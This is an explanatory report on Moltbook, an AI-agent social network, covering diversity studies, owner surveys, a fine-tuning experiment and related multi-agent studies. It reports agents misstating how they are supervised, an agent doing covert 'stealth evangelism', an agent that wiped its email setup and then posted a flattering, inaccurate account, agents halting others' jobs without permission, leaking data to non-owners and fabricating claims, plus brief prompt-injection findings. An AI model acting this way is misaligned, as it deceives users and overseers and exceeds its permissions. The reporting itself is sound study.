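The score is the average distance over all pairs of an agent's posts. For two posts, R² equals (1 + u · v) / 2, so nR² − 1 is u · v. Since n − 1 is 1, the score is 1 − u · v, the distance between the two posts. An agent with two identical posts and a third at a distance of 0.6 from both scores 0.4, the average of 0, 0.6 and 0.6.

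A second score measures how much an agent differs from its peers. For each text, the researchers found the five closest texts that other agents wrote in the same week, taking at most one per agent, and averaged the distances to them.

### Narrow from the start, and narrower with age

Agents that the researchers could follow for at least eight weeks had an average variety of 0.49 within a week, compared with 0.79 for Reddit users. These agents were also closer to their peers, at an average distance of 0.32, compared with 0.50 for Reddit users.

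The comparison with Reddit is rough because the researchers matched the two groups by calendar period and minimum length of activity, but not by topic or amount of writing. About 90 per cent of the Reddit texts were comments, and they came from 34,178 communities. Someone who comments on a football match and then on a recipe gets a high score partly because the posts they answered were different. Still, a gap of 0.30 is large, and every weekly score in the long-lived groups of agents was below the median for Reddit users.

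Across 1,793 agents, variety fell by an average of 0.013 a week over an agent's first four weeks. The total drop between the first week and the fourth was about 0.04, or roughly an eighth of the gap with Reddit, so most of the gap was there from the beginning, as one would expect of agents that run on a few similar models and often start from the same default files.

The researchers found that older agents were less varied than younger ones in the same week, by 0.010 for each week of age. Groups that started at different dates also each narrowed over their own first weeks. This is good evidence that narrowing goes with an agent's age, rather than with a change across the whole site such as a new version of a popular model, but it doesn't show the cause. Agents could narrow without any influence from each other. A first week often includes an introduction and some experimenting by the owner,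 after which the agent settles into a routine. An agent also rereads its own notes, which can keep leading it back to the same subjects.

"Collapse" seems too strong a word. Among 520 agents followed for eight weeks, the variety of their writing fell by an average of only about 0.005 a week. Of the 2,612 agents with at least four weeks of data, 65 per cent became less varied in their writing, but the trend was statistically significant for only 13 per cent, and another 7 per cent became significantly more varied.

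The evidence that agents grew more alike is weaker still. Their distance from peers fell by an average of 0.0024 a week over the first four weeks. But in the period before 8 April, when the crawls were most complete, only 51 per cent of agents moved closer to their peers. Over the whole period, significant moves away were more common than significant moves closer. According to the study's abstract, output grew more similar across agents, which is true on average but not for most agents.

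Other studies looked at the site as a whole instead of following individual agents. Li, Li and Zhou found that the average content of posts settled quickly in the first twelve days, while individual posts remained varied. This is compatible with the Chicago result, since twelve days is too short to show much of a monthly decline and new agents kept arriving. Di Ciocco and colleagues found that posts within a Moltbook community were more alike than posts within an early Reddit community, and that Moltbook's communities differed less from one another. Those differences shrank further over six months.

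Li reported a variety of 0.98 to 0.99 among an agent's own posts, for agents with at least five posts. The scale depends on how the embeddings were made, so this figure can't be compared with the lower variety the Chicago study found among unrelated Reddit posts.

### Which agents stayed varied

The Chicago researchers analysed only 30,076 of the agents. They kept accounts that were at least 15 days old and had at least ten posts or comments at fairly regular intervals, with no more than one gap of over a week. They wanted agents that ran on a schedule, not accounts that a person operated by hand or soon abandoned.

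| Group | Agents | Median items per week | Median weeks observed | Average share of comments | Median variety in first week |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents | 181,582 | 4 | 1 | 16% | 0.31 |
| Regular agents | 30,076 | 17 | 1 | 7% | 0.17 |
| Regular, at least four weeks, owner on X | 2,525 | 35 | 6 | 48% | 0.52 |
| Owners whom the researchers considered contacting | 1,494 | 43 | 8 | 55% | 0.54 |

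The regular agents were much less varied than the site as a whole, even in their first week. They rarely commented, and most were active mainly in February, when token minting peaked. Minting scripts would pass the researchers' test, so the 30,076 regular agents probably include many of them. This matters less for the comparison with Reddit and the weekly declines in variety, which are based on longer-lived agents.

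The study classed 3,818 of its 30,076 agents, or 12.7 per cent, as having stayed varied because they ranked in the top fifth both for variety and for distance from their peers. If the two measures were unrelated, 4 per cent of agents would be in the top fifth on both, and if they ranked agents identically, 20 per cent would. The 12.7 per cent therefore mostly reflects how closely the measures are related, and it would be the same if every agent's scores had fallen by half.

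Only 365 of the 3,818 agents had at least four weeks of data, and 294 of those showed no significant fall in rank. Their writing may still have narrowed, because an agent keeps its rank if the others' writing narrows at the same pace. But the differences between agents persist. Of the 50 agents that ranked highest in the odd-numbered weeks, 84 per cent were in the top quarter on both measures in the even-numbered weeks.

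Communities with more of these distinctive agents had slightly more varied posts from the other agents. In the main analysis, each extra percentage point of distinctive agents was associated with a 0.34 per cent increase in the variety of the other agents' posts. The estimate was positive in all six versions of the analysis, but statistically distinguishable from zero in only two. An event that gave every agent in a community something new to write about could also produce this pattern.

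### What owners did with their agents

The researchers interviewed 11 owners in July and August, some with varied agents and some with more typical ones. All were men, and eight worked in technology. They often mentioned curiosity as a reason for joining. The study's title comes from an owner who was "looking for something weird to happen" and had avoided giving his agent a narrow task. He talked with it at length about culture, ideas and the books that had influenced him, which he described as giving it "a library card".

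Others had more practical aims. One connected his agent to an investment-analysis system and hoped its posts would raise points he hadn't considered. Another considered using his as a "brand ambassador" for his company. A third used his agent for promotion and said he didn't much care what it wrote as long as it earned karma and the site didn't flag it as spam.

The promotional agent described its instructions when the researchers sent it questions through its owner. It was supposed to write about how agents can reason but can't act in the physical world, so that other agents would want to hire a human. It could mention the owner's product only if another agent asked how to get around that limit. The agent called this "stealth evangelism" and wrote that "the strategy is fixed; the execution is mine". On the forum, such a post would look like an agent reflecting on its own limits. The owner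 had chosen the subject and the purpose, but by the agent's account he didn't write the words.

But agents can be wrong about how they are supervised. One told the researchers that it couldn't post a reply without its owner's approval, and that this approval made its agency possible. The agent posted automatically every three hours, and its owner said the system had no approval step.

For the survey, the researchers invited 285 owners and received 53 usable answers. Fifty of these owners (94 per cent) had changed their agent's set-up at some point, and 35 (66 per cent) did so at least weekly. About half had supplied material of their own, and 45 per cent had given the agent a persona. Asked for up to two reasons for keeping the agent on Moltbook, 28 chose experimenting, learning or research, and 22 chose taking part in a community.

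These owners were involved, but much of the work they described was adjusting the agent between posts. One man's agent had started with food affordability, a subject he knew from volunteering. He broadened its focus to finance when he noticed that it was "always responding to the same stuff". Another owner fed his agent theology, an invented religion and slug biology. He warned other owners that they would end up with "agents writing about agents for agents writing about agents" unless they fed their agents something that isn't about AI.

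Owners of repetitive agents often noticed the problem too. One described a period when his agent gave identical replies to different posts, which he called "a complete loss of individuality". The owner who cared mainly about karma saw the same names throughout the threads and wondered whether his agent had become too focused. In the survey, nearly two-thirds of owners said they often saw different agents make the same point. Owners of varied agents were about as likely to say this as the rest.

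The owners differed more in what they wanted from their agents. Among owners of more varied agents, 69 per cent chose originality as one of the main qualities by which they judged their agent, compared with 39 per cent among owners of less varied agents. The latter most often chose accuracy and reliability. For an owner who wants the same careful market summary every day, low variety is a sign that the agent is working as intended.

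Owners of more varied and less varied agents made changes about equally often, but they changed different things. In their latest change, 13 of 33 owners of more varied agents altered the model, tools or sources of information, compared with one of 17 owners of less varied agents. Owners of less varied agents more often changed the agent's memory or stored context. New sources may keep an agent varied, or owners of repetitive agents may edit the memory files because they suspect those files cause the repetition. The survey has too few answers to distinguish between these explanations.

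About two-thirds of owners who answered the question also thought that reactions from other agents had substantially influenced their own agents, but measurements of the posts have found little lasting influence. Owners can see notes and private conversations that a crawl misses, but they may credit other agents with changes that had another cause.

### The agents that owners abandoned

The survey covers an unusually committed group. Owners were eligible only if their agent had at least four active weeks, some activity in the twelve weeks before the June crawl and above-average distance from its peers. Only 1,595 agents, fewer than 1 per cent of those that had ever posted or commented, met even the two activity requirements. The researchers also had to find the owners through X, and 213 of the 1,494 accounts they looked up were suspended or no longer existed under the same name.

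Most agents stopped much sooner. *Let There Be Claws*, which covers the site's first twelve days, found a median of 2.48 minutes between an account's first and last action, and only 13.1 per cent of accounts lasted 72 hours. These figures underestimate how long agents remained active, because an account that joined on the last day couldn't have lasted 72 hours in the data. But they suggest that many owners tried the site once and left.

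Li classed 629 agents as autonomous in the early data, and 474 of them posted nothing in the rest of the sample, which ended on 10 February. Li suggests that many were experiments their owners had dropped. The later period lasted only about five days, so some may have returned afterwards.

Zerhoudi and colleagues followed agents until 9 March. By then, 92.7 per cent of the 53,809 agents with at least five actions had been silent for more than two days. That figure could include agents that posted once a week, but the number last seen in early February suggests that most had left. The largest group disappeared around 1 and 2 February, which the researchers connect with a burst of new accounts. Moltbook had also just reset every API key, so many owners may not have bothered to reconnect.

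The decline continued through the summer. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia found that the number of agents active each week fell more than 90% from its peak during the launch. By early October only a few dozen new agents were joining each day, but the site still received about 10,000 posts a day.

An agent that disappears from Moltbook may still be running on its owner's computer, with access to the same files and accounts. An owner may also lose interest while the agent keeps posting, since the heartbeat doesn't depend on anyone reading the results. Neither kind of owner is likely to answer a survey about how they shape their agent, so the 66 per cent of respondents who made weekly changes aren't representative of owners in general.

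### Training a model on Moltbook posts

Text from the forum could also affect models that were never used there. To test this, Brach and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the titles and text of about 232,000 posts from Moltbook's first twelve days. They used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a smaller set of added weights. The three runs used progressively more added weights and went through the posts once, twice or three times.

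They then tested the models on TruthfulQA, whose questions people often answer with a popular misconception. In the version reported here, the model has to pick the one true answer from a list. The original model got 36.6 per cent right, and the most heavily trained Moltbook model got 18.7 per cent.

Brach and colleagues also trained the same model on an equal number of Reddit posts with the same settings, and its score fell to 21.4 per cent. This comparison weakens the evidence that agents' writing in particular makes a model less truthful.

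| Training data | Strength | TruthfulQA, % correct | Alignment score, 1 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 36.6 | 93.1 ± 3.7 |
| Moltbook | low | 23.1 | 90.6 ± 3.9 |
| Moltbook | medium | 21.2 | 80.0 ± 15.3 |
| Moltbook | high | 18.7 | 92.5 ± 6.6 |
| Reddit | low | 20.9 | 92.5 ± 4.1 |
| Reddit | medium | 21.3 | 75.0 ± 16.8 |
| Reddit | high | 21.4 | 86.9 ± 2.6 |

Most of the fall therefore can't be explained by agents having written the text. The Moltbook model did worse than the Reddit model at the highest strength but better at the lowest, and their averages over the three strengths are almost the same, at 21.0 and 21.2 per cent. TruthfulQA has 817 questions, so the difference of 2.7 points at the highest strength is about 22 questions, which could easily be chance.

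The test's questions also have four or five possible answers, so random guessing would score between 20 and 25 per cent. All the trained models scored at about that level or slightly below, so the test could have missed a difference if Moltbook posts were somewhat more harmful than Reddit posts.

Brach and colleagues attribute the fall to training on social media in general. That is plausible, but they didn't train a third model on something like encyclopedia articles for comparison. Training a chat model on any large collection of raw text might weaken what it had learned about answering questions. The Reddit and Moltbook samples had the same number of posts, but not necessarily the same amount of text.

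The alignment scores come from a test for emergent misalignment, which occurs when training on one kind of material makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Brach and colleagues asked each model a set of open questions ten times, and another model, DeepSeek-3.2, scored the answers. The model with the most Moltbook training scored 92.5, almost the same as the original, so the scores don't show the consistent decline in alignment that Brach and colleagues describe after training on Moltbook.

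The medium-strength Moltbook model scored lower, at 80.0, but the margin of error was 15.3 points, so the result is compatible with no change or with a fall of nearly 30 points. The Reddit model at the same strength scored lower still. The most precise sign of a decline is in the most heavily trained Reddit model. These results give no reason to think Moltbook posts are worse for alignment than Reddit posts, but they are too noisy to rule it out.

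### How the posts could reach later models

Developers train language models largely on text collected from the public web, and anyone can read Moltbook. Crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, find new ones by following links. Moltbook's posts link mostly to Moltbook itself, so a crawler that reaches one post can easily find many others. Brach and colleagues found 13,352 such links, nearly three times as many as to GitHub, the next most common destination. The posts are also available as datasets, including the one that Brach and colleagues released.

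Moltbook contains little text by the standards of model training. If the average lengths from the first twelve days held, the 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments that De Marzo, Marin and Garcia collected would contain a little over a billion words. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on 18 trillion tokens, so all of Moltbook would make up about one part in 10,000 of a collection that size. The concentration in the experiment was far higher, because the model's last stage of training used only Moltbook posts.

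Developers also remove much of such material before training. About 16 per cent of the posts in the Moltbook Files had embeddings identical to those of other posts, mostly because agents used templates, and standard filters would catch many of them. A developer could also exclude the whole site by its address. Posts that people have copied into news articles, blogs and other forums are harder to exclude, and those are disproportionately the manifestos and the scripture.

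There is much less text in which AI agents describe their owners, their memory and how they behave among themselves than there is about football or cooking, so Moltbook could matter more on this subject than its size suggests. A later model might learn from its posts how an agent is supposed to sound. Brach and colleagues mention such a transfer of traits as a possible risk, but their experiment didn't test for it.

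Brach and colleagues recommend treating crawls of agent forums like other unfiltered social media, with additional checks for leaked passwords and keys and for pages that mainly link to one another. That fits their results on truthfulness, but the Chicago study suggests that a model trained on repetitive text may itself become more repetitive. They scored their models for truthfulness, alignment and coherence, but not for variety. The Chicago study's embedding measure would also work for comparing how varied the Moltbook and Reddit models' answers are when both get the same prompts.

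## Other agent networks, and experiments with agents that serve different people

Social networks for AI agents existed before Moltbook. Chirper, modelled on X, opened in April 2023 and had more than 45,000 accounts by July, according to *Are you in a Masquerade?* (2023). Dozens more appeared in the weeks after Moltbook's launch, with different rules on who could join, whether posts carried a name and how agents could pay each other. On these sites, it is still unclear what owners told their agents to do. A few experiments avoid that problem because the researchers set up the agents themselves.

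### Chirper

A person creates a Chirper agent by writing a short description of its identity, interests and personality, and the site then runs the agent. According to *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026), the site offers the agent a few possible actions at a time, such as following an account or liking a post, and the language model picks one. Chirper's users influence their agents mainly through the description, whereas a Moltbook owner can dictate a post at any moment. The site first used ChatGPT and later Claude 3.7, so it was still running in 2025, but it is unclear whether it is running now.

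*An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) analysed 7 million English posts by about 32,000 Chirper agents up to May 2024. Humans were the seventh most popular topic. Agents used the hashtags #KillAllHumans and #SaveHumanity, and those that wrote about humans split into a clearly hostile group and a clearly friendly one. The topic had little connection with the subjects of the descriptions people had written for the agents.

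Similar posts had appeared about two years earlier on a site where nobody dictated them, which qualifies Li's conclusion that people drove the anti-human posts on Moltbook. But people may still have influenced which side an agent took. A program that guessed each agent's attitude to humans from its description alone scored 80 out of 100 on F1, a measure of accuracy, and adding the posts and opinions of connected agents raised the score only to 83. Some of that 80 may reflect one camp being larger than the other.

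Hashemi and Macy also found that 31 per cent of agents had written at least one toxic post. A low rate of toxicity could produce that share, because the average agent wrote about 220 posts. If one post in 600 were toxic, about 31 per cent of agents with that many posts would have written at least one toxic post.

On Chirper, 42.8 per cent of follows were mutual, about the same share as on human networks. The much lower figures for Moltbook count returned comments, which take more effort than follows. Chirper's memory system may also have made mutual follows more common. The site keeps a short summary of whether an agent's past encounters with another agent were good or bad, while a Moltbook agent has only the notes it wrote itself.

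The similarity of posts by connected agents on Chirper also rose about sixfold over a year, even among agents that had started without a description. Hashemi and Macy see this as a sign of social influence. However, the same thing would happen if all writing on the site converged, for example after a change of model. Chirper posts also became easier for an AI-text detector to recognise over time, which points to some change across the whole site. Comparing connected agents with unconnected ones over the same period would help to separate the two explanations.

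### Networks that followed Moltbook

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that by February 2026, a directory called Moltiverse listed more than 50 sites for agents. The sites included counterparts of Tinder, LinkedIn and YouTube, and a service that let agents hire people for physical tasks.

MoltX, an imitation of X, opened on 3 February, according to Product Hunt's *MoltX* (2026). Agents join much as they do on Moltbook, with a skill file, a heartbeat and a tweet from the owner. Microlaunch adds that MoltX connects to tools that let agents launch tokens and manage wallets. This makes promotion easier on a type of site where it was already common.

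Other sites let agents post anonymously. 4claw, a moderated imageboard in the style of 4chan, bans illegal content, harassment and the publication of people's private details. An agent can hide its name from readers, but 4claw can still trace the post to an account. Each agent may post ten times a minute, while Moltbook allows one post every half-hour. 4claw also deletes threads automatically when it runs out of room, so a flood of spam could erase other agents' conversations.

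MoltyChan has no owners, claims or verification. Before posting, an agent's computer has to complete a proof of work, a calculation that takes some computing effort. Mass posting therefore requires more computation, which Moltbook's free registration did not require, but a person with a script can do the calculation too. AgentChan, another anonymous board, uses a cryptographic entry test. Remote OpenClaw's *agentchan-org* lists about 1,400 installations of its skill, so at most about that many of those users have posted through it.

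Anonymity also removes most of the data researchers used to study Moltbook. They could measure the intervals between an agent's posts, whether agents returned comments, and how an agent's writing changed only because each account kept the same name. On an anonymous board, ten posts may come from ten agents or from one.

Clawstr lets an agent control its own account. It runs on Nostr, an open system in which an account is a pair of cryptographic keys and many independent servers store the posts. An agent can create its own keys, join topic communities called subclaws, and send or receive Bitcoin. In *Clawstr*, the launch announcement, Gleason presents the site as an answer to Moltbook's leaked emails and its requirement that agents have a "human babysitter".

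Clawstr has no central database to leak, but it also has no operator who can delete spam from every server or replace a stolen key. Moltbook could reset everybody's keys after its leak, while a thief who copies an agent's private key on Nostr can keep using that agent's identity. JeffG, a Nostr user who followed the agents' conversations, listed replacing keys as one of their topics.

Clawstr makes it no easier to tell whether a person or an agent wrote a post. The label that marks a post as an agent's is part of what the sender submits, so a person can add it too. Occasionally the text itself shows that an agent wrote it. One reply by forgemaster appears to contain the model's private reasoning, including a plan to write something "concise, opinionated". A language model almost certainly wrote that text, and the phrase may come from instructions from the agent's owner.

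The Colony, by contrast, admits humans openly, so people who want to join the discussion have less reason to pose as agents. Its *Guide for Humans* describes a forum combined with a marketplace where agents can take paid work. Agents don't need a human to sign them up, and linking an agent to an owner is optional.

In China, a ByteDance team released InStreet, a network for agents that write in Chinese, on 9 March, according to BestHub's *How Meta’s Moltbook and ByteDance’s InStreet Are Redefining AI Community Platforms*. New alternatives to Moltbook were still appearing in October, when ClawBeat's *dont Show HN:made a better Moltbook(Meta) alt. for agents* (2026), an AI-generated summary, described a site called The Collectives. It is unclear how many agents use these newer networks or which are still active.

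### From a simulated town to agents with owners

*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that Moltbook has the scale of a society, but that its public posts can't show how independent the agents were or what goals they had. Experiments are smaller, but researchers can determine both. In 2023, Joon Sung Park and colleagues placed 25 agents in a simulated town, where the agents interacted on their own. Lee and colleagues point out that these agents had cooperative goals. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when agents work for people who want different things.

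Ariel Flint Ashery and colleagues later showed that groups of agents can settle on shared conventions and develop biases that the individual agents don't have. So the lack of clear norms on Moltbook doesn't mean that language models can't form them. But the experiment used nearly identical agents and only two competing conventions, a much easier setting than a forum with thousands of topics.

Researchers can also send their own agents to Moltbook. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* did this in four parallel experiments that varied the agents' personalities, models and rules. With this method, researchers know what their own agents were told, but not who controlled the agents that theirs met.

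### OpenClaw agents among several people

The experiment in *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) came closest to Moltbook's conditions. In early 2026, the team put six OpenClaw agents on two Discord servers and gave them email, persistent memory and the ability to run programs. Each agent had an owner, but other people could write to it too. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail.

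The agents followed most requests from people other than their owners, as long as the requests didn't look harmful. One gave a list of 124 emails to a researcher who was not its owner. Another refused to reveal a Social Security number, but sent the whole email containing it when asked for the email. The study also describes unsafe practices passing between agents, and attacks that the agents resisted.

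This supports what Zenity Labs found with Moltbook posts, where blunt injections mostly failed and a link in an interesting post worked better. It also limits what we can conclude from the warnings that Manik and Wang found in Moltbook comments, because an agent may object to an instruction that looks risky and still obey a harmful one that looks ordinary. Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures, so their study doesn't show how often this happens.

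The agents rarely started projects of their own. They usually asked their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act independently. This makes it less likely that an OpenClaw agent of that period would found a church or organise a strike without some direction. The finding is weaker evidence about ordinary Moltbook posts, because Moltbook's heartbeat file contains instructions that agents follow on each visit.

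Scheduled tasks, including the heartbeat, often didn't run, partly because of bugs that an update on 10 February addressed. This is another reason unprompted agents could look irregular in Li's data, which end on that date.

One incident led to a Moltbook post whose origin is fully documented. A researcher gave an agent called Ash a secret and then asked it to delete the email containing the secret. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. After the researcher approved a more drastic solution, Ash wiped its own email set-up, which its owner then had to reinstall. The email was still in the mailbox on the provider's website.

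The next day, the owner asked Ash to summarise the previous day and post about it. Ash wrote on Moltbook that "Nuclear options work" and presented the episode as proof that it would refuse harmful requests. The owner had chosen the subject, but the wording and the flattering interpretation were Ash's. Another agent then put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. The post described a real event, but Moltbook readers could not know that the deletion had failed or that the owner had asked for the post.

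### One agent for everyone or one each

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested what happens when people with competing needs each have their own agent. They built 77 scenarios in four settings. In one arrangement, a single agent served everybody. In the others, each person had a separate agent, which either could or could not message the other agents. They usually ran each arrangement 20 times per scenario.

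The table gives results for two Claude models, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, in that order. The separate agents in it could communicate.

| What people shared | Measure of success | One agent for all | One agent each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% / 32% | 30% / 12% |
| A queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of code added, as a share of the best possible | 92% / 93% | 81% / 78% |
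| A clinic's full calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 84.3% / 74.2% | 70.5% / 65.3% |
| A group order or booking | One person's special request honoured | about twice the rate of separate agents | – |

With the computing budget, many agents in large groups did nothing. The share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66 per cent in groups of four to 10 per cent in groups of sixteen. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did.

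These takeovers often raised the group's score, which shows a difficulty with the measure. The score counts the total value of finished work, but each agent knew only what its own user wanted, so an agent can serve its user well and still lower the total. The inactive agents failed more clearly, because doing nothing didn't help their users either.

The experiment is relevant to Moltbook's crowded feed, where each owner gained from posting more but all competed for the same limited attention. It suggests that separate agents may handle such a conflict badly even when nobody is running a spam script. It doesn't explain Moltbook's inactive accounts, many of which probably never had a running agent.

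In the group orders, agents often acted before they had read their messages. The special request had been sent to the agent that placed the order in 94 to 99 per cent of cases, but it was in the model's input in only 47 to 67 per cent. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read all its messages. Opus 5 agents honoured 73 per cent of the requests with the check, compared with 46 per cent in a rerun without it. This supports the view that Moltbook's one-way conversations are due in large part to the software, since an agent can't answer a comment that never reaches its model.

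More communication didn't always help. At the clinic, Opus 5 agents succeeded in 81 per cent of cases without direct messages and about 70 per cent with them. Agents without direct messages could still coordinate through shared patient notes and the calendar, much as the agents on the public wiki did through its pages.

The experiment also gives reason to be cautious about the stories agents tell. In more than half of the group-order runs with Claude agents, at least one agent made a claim about a person that its information didn't support. Opus 5 judged which claims were fabricated, including those made by agents running on Opus 5, and the researchers didn't check its judgements against human ones.

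Adding a lead agent to direct the others helped with the computing budget. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight beat the single agent, but the single agent had no such instruction, which may explain part of the gain. In the code queue, Opus 5 agents that knew the priority order did about as well without a lead as with one. A lead made almost no difference to the group orders, where unread messages were the main problem.

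### Teams in which nobody checked the whole

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) reports the other experiment, which compared a single agent with teams of nine agents running on the same model. In each team, a manager divided a programming task among eight coders. The agents had no separate owners and all worked towards the same goals.

In the first task, the agents had to write a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. The test had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so treating only the 27 patients needed to reach the first target and discharging the rest would cost an average of $1,445. The agents couldn't meet both targets, so they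 had to decide how much safety to give up.

Teams running on Anthropic's Mythos Preview caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent on the same model. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about one point for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and 12 to 17 points for the other models. How a model behaves alone is therefore a poor guide to how a team of copies will behave.

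Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Coders tended to finish their own part without testing the whole program, and were less likely to fix a problem they found outside it. Averaged across the models, a single agent scored 24 points higher than a team. Once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points.

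That calculation may overstate the effect. The language model that labelled these behaviours was given the final result before it read the agents' transcripts. It had to quote evidence, but it may still have labelled neglect more readily in runs that ended badly. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Two remedies worked best together. The manager wrote a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole program, and made one coder responsible for meeting them, with permission to change any file. With both remedies, the sepsis teams again did as well as a single agent. Teams on the news task came within a few points of a single agent on every model except Opus 4.6, which remained 8 points behind. A similar combination also worked best in a test with consulting proposals.

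Asking agents to review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. These results qualify Manik and Wang's idea that Moltbook agents regulated one another through warnings. An agent that commented on a dangerous post couldn't remove it and had no duty to check whether others had followed it. The experiment can't show that diffusion of responsibility kept other Moltbook agents silent, because nobody knows how many of them read such a post or whether their owners would have wanted them to respond.

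## What observers concluded from Moltbook

Most of the well-known opinions about Moltbook date from its first ten days, when commentators had many posts and screenshots but very few measurements. Some thought they were seeing the start of runaway AI, while others thought humans were controlling what the agents did. Security researchers worried more about how much access owners had given their agents.

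### An early sign of runaway AI

Elon Musk was reacting to a post by Andrej Karpathy when he wrote of "the very early stages of the singularity." Musk added only that humanity uses a tiny fraction of the Sun's power. Ma (2026) notes in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk to one another...* that Musk had also answered "Yeah" when a board member of a crypto company wrote that we were in the singularity. Musk gave no argument in either post. A singularity, in the usual sense, involves AI that improves itself beyond human control, but nothing that agents wrote on Moltbook changed the models they ran on.

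Karpathy called Moltbook a "dumpster fire" in a post defending his interest in it, which the writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Welcome to Moltbook*. Because he had praised the site shortly before, he is often said to have changed his mind. But in the same post he wrote that nobody had ever connected so many capable agents, each with its own data and tools, through one lasting place to write. He thought his critics were looking at the current state of the technology, while he was looking at how fast it was improving. He concluded, "I am not overhyping large networks of autonomous LLM agents in principle".

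He also advised people not to run the software. He said he had tested it only on an isolated machine and "even then I was scared" (Roytburg, 2026, *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*).

Karpathy's figure of 150,000 agents counted registrations, and far fewer were active. The site also worked poorly as a shared memory because posts soon dropped out of the feed and agents forgot most of what they read. A bigger problem is that the argument from the rate of progress hardly depends on Moltbook. It gives little weight to the agents' current state, so what they posted in January can't be much evidence for the argument.

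He predicted coordinated activity resembling a botnet, and the spam campaigns fit that description. He also thought "viruses of text" might spread between agents. People tried to create them on Moltbook, but researchers have found none that spread widely there.

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the best case for Moltbook as an early sign. *Into the mist* (Clark, 2026) compares it to a Wright brothers demonstration and calls it the first "agent ecology" to combine scale with the messiness of the real world. On this view, the quality of the posts matters as little as how far the first aeroplane flew. Clark asked what would happen once agents could trade, hire humans, or leave messages that influence later agents.

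Chirper had tens of thousands of agents three years before Moltbook. The only new thing about Moltbook was that its agents could also act outside the site, though that is still an important difference. Some of Clark's questions also turned out to be good. Agents were soon earning fees from crypto tokens, and in June thousands of agents with no memory of their own helped one another through a public wiki.

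The weakest arguments for runaway AI treated dramatic posts as evidence of dramatic capabilities. A model can easily write a plan to overthrow humanity, but that doesn't show it could carry the plan out. Hostile posts were also unusual. Zhang and colleagues found 21 times as much pro-human as anti-human sentiment.

Duller posts were better evidence of capability. For example, the one about controlling an Android phone included a setup guide that others could try. When Scott Alexander first looked at the site, its most upvoted post was about a routine coding task.

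### Theatre

Will Douglas Heaven of MIT Technology Review called Moltbook "AI theater". *On Moltbook* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the magazine's argument that people posing as bots had written many of the viral comments. The magazine added that people also directed the posts that bots did write, making them "more puppetry than autonomy". Cobus Greyling of the AI company Kore.ai told the magazine that "nothing happens without explicit human direction".

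The first point is right about several famous screenshots. The second equates setting up an agent with directing each post. A puppeteer controls every movement, but an owner who installs the heartbeat and leaves the agent running has only arranged for it to visit the site, and may or may not have chosen the subject of its posts. Greyling's statement is therefore too strong, although it fairly describes agents whose owners dictated their posts.

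The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 wrote that "Everything about Moltbook is hype". It pointed out that one person could register many agents and that humans could post as agents. Those are good reasons to distrust the site's user count and the name on any particular post, but they don't rule out that some agents wrote posts of their own.

Other critics thought the agents were copying their training data. The Economist suggested that the posts seemed reflective because models learn from huge numbers of social media conversations. Simon Willison told the New York Times that most of the content was "complete slop" in which bots played out science fiction they had seen in training. In *A Social Network for A.I. Bots Only. No Humans Allowed*, his blog post about the interview, Willison recalls that the reporter wanted to describe him as "intrigued" by the bots' talk, and that he asked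 for "entertained" because he had seen this kind of thing before.

Willison also took Moltbook as evidence that agents had become much more powerful within a few months and that people really wanted them. This is consistent with calling the posts slop, because an agent can write clichés about consciousness and still do useful work on its owner's computer.

Critics often combine two explanations for the posts: that people staged them, and that the models copied their training data. A manifesto dictated by a person is little evidence about the model. But if the model wrote it unprompted because its training data is full of stories about robot rebellions, then it tends to write such things around other agents, and its developer would want to know that. Evidence of copying therefore weakens the case that people staged the posts.

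Mowshowitz accepts that any viral post may be fake, and thinks the most viral ones are the most likely to be. But he argues that nearly all of them resemble things models have done elsewhere, so the behaviour can be real even if a screenshot of it is fake. He also found most of the site boring and clichéd, as one would expect if the agents were repeating familiar material.

The economist Alex Tabarrok, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argued that for many questions it doesn't matter whether AIs really have wants and goals, as long as they act as if they do. This is a good reply to people who dismiss AI because it isn't conscious. But on Moltbook the agents mostly wrote as if they had goals, and there is much less evidence that they acted on them.

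### Imitation with real effects

Scott Alexander focused on this gap between writing and acting. In his first Astral Codex Ten post about Moltbook, he placed the site somewhere between "AIs imitating a social network" and "AIs actually having a social network". He called it a bent mirror in which everyone could see what they wanted. In his second post, he set aside whether the agents were conscious and asked whether what they wrote had real causes and effects.

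For example, an agents' religion that forbids using tools on the Sabbath would have a real effect if it held up their owners' projects one day a week. Complaints by agents about losing their memories would have one too if the agents then built software that improved their memory. Alexander also counted effects within the site, such as agents organising against spam or a good idea spreading among them.

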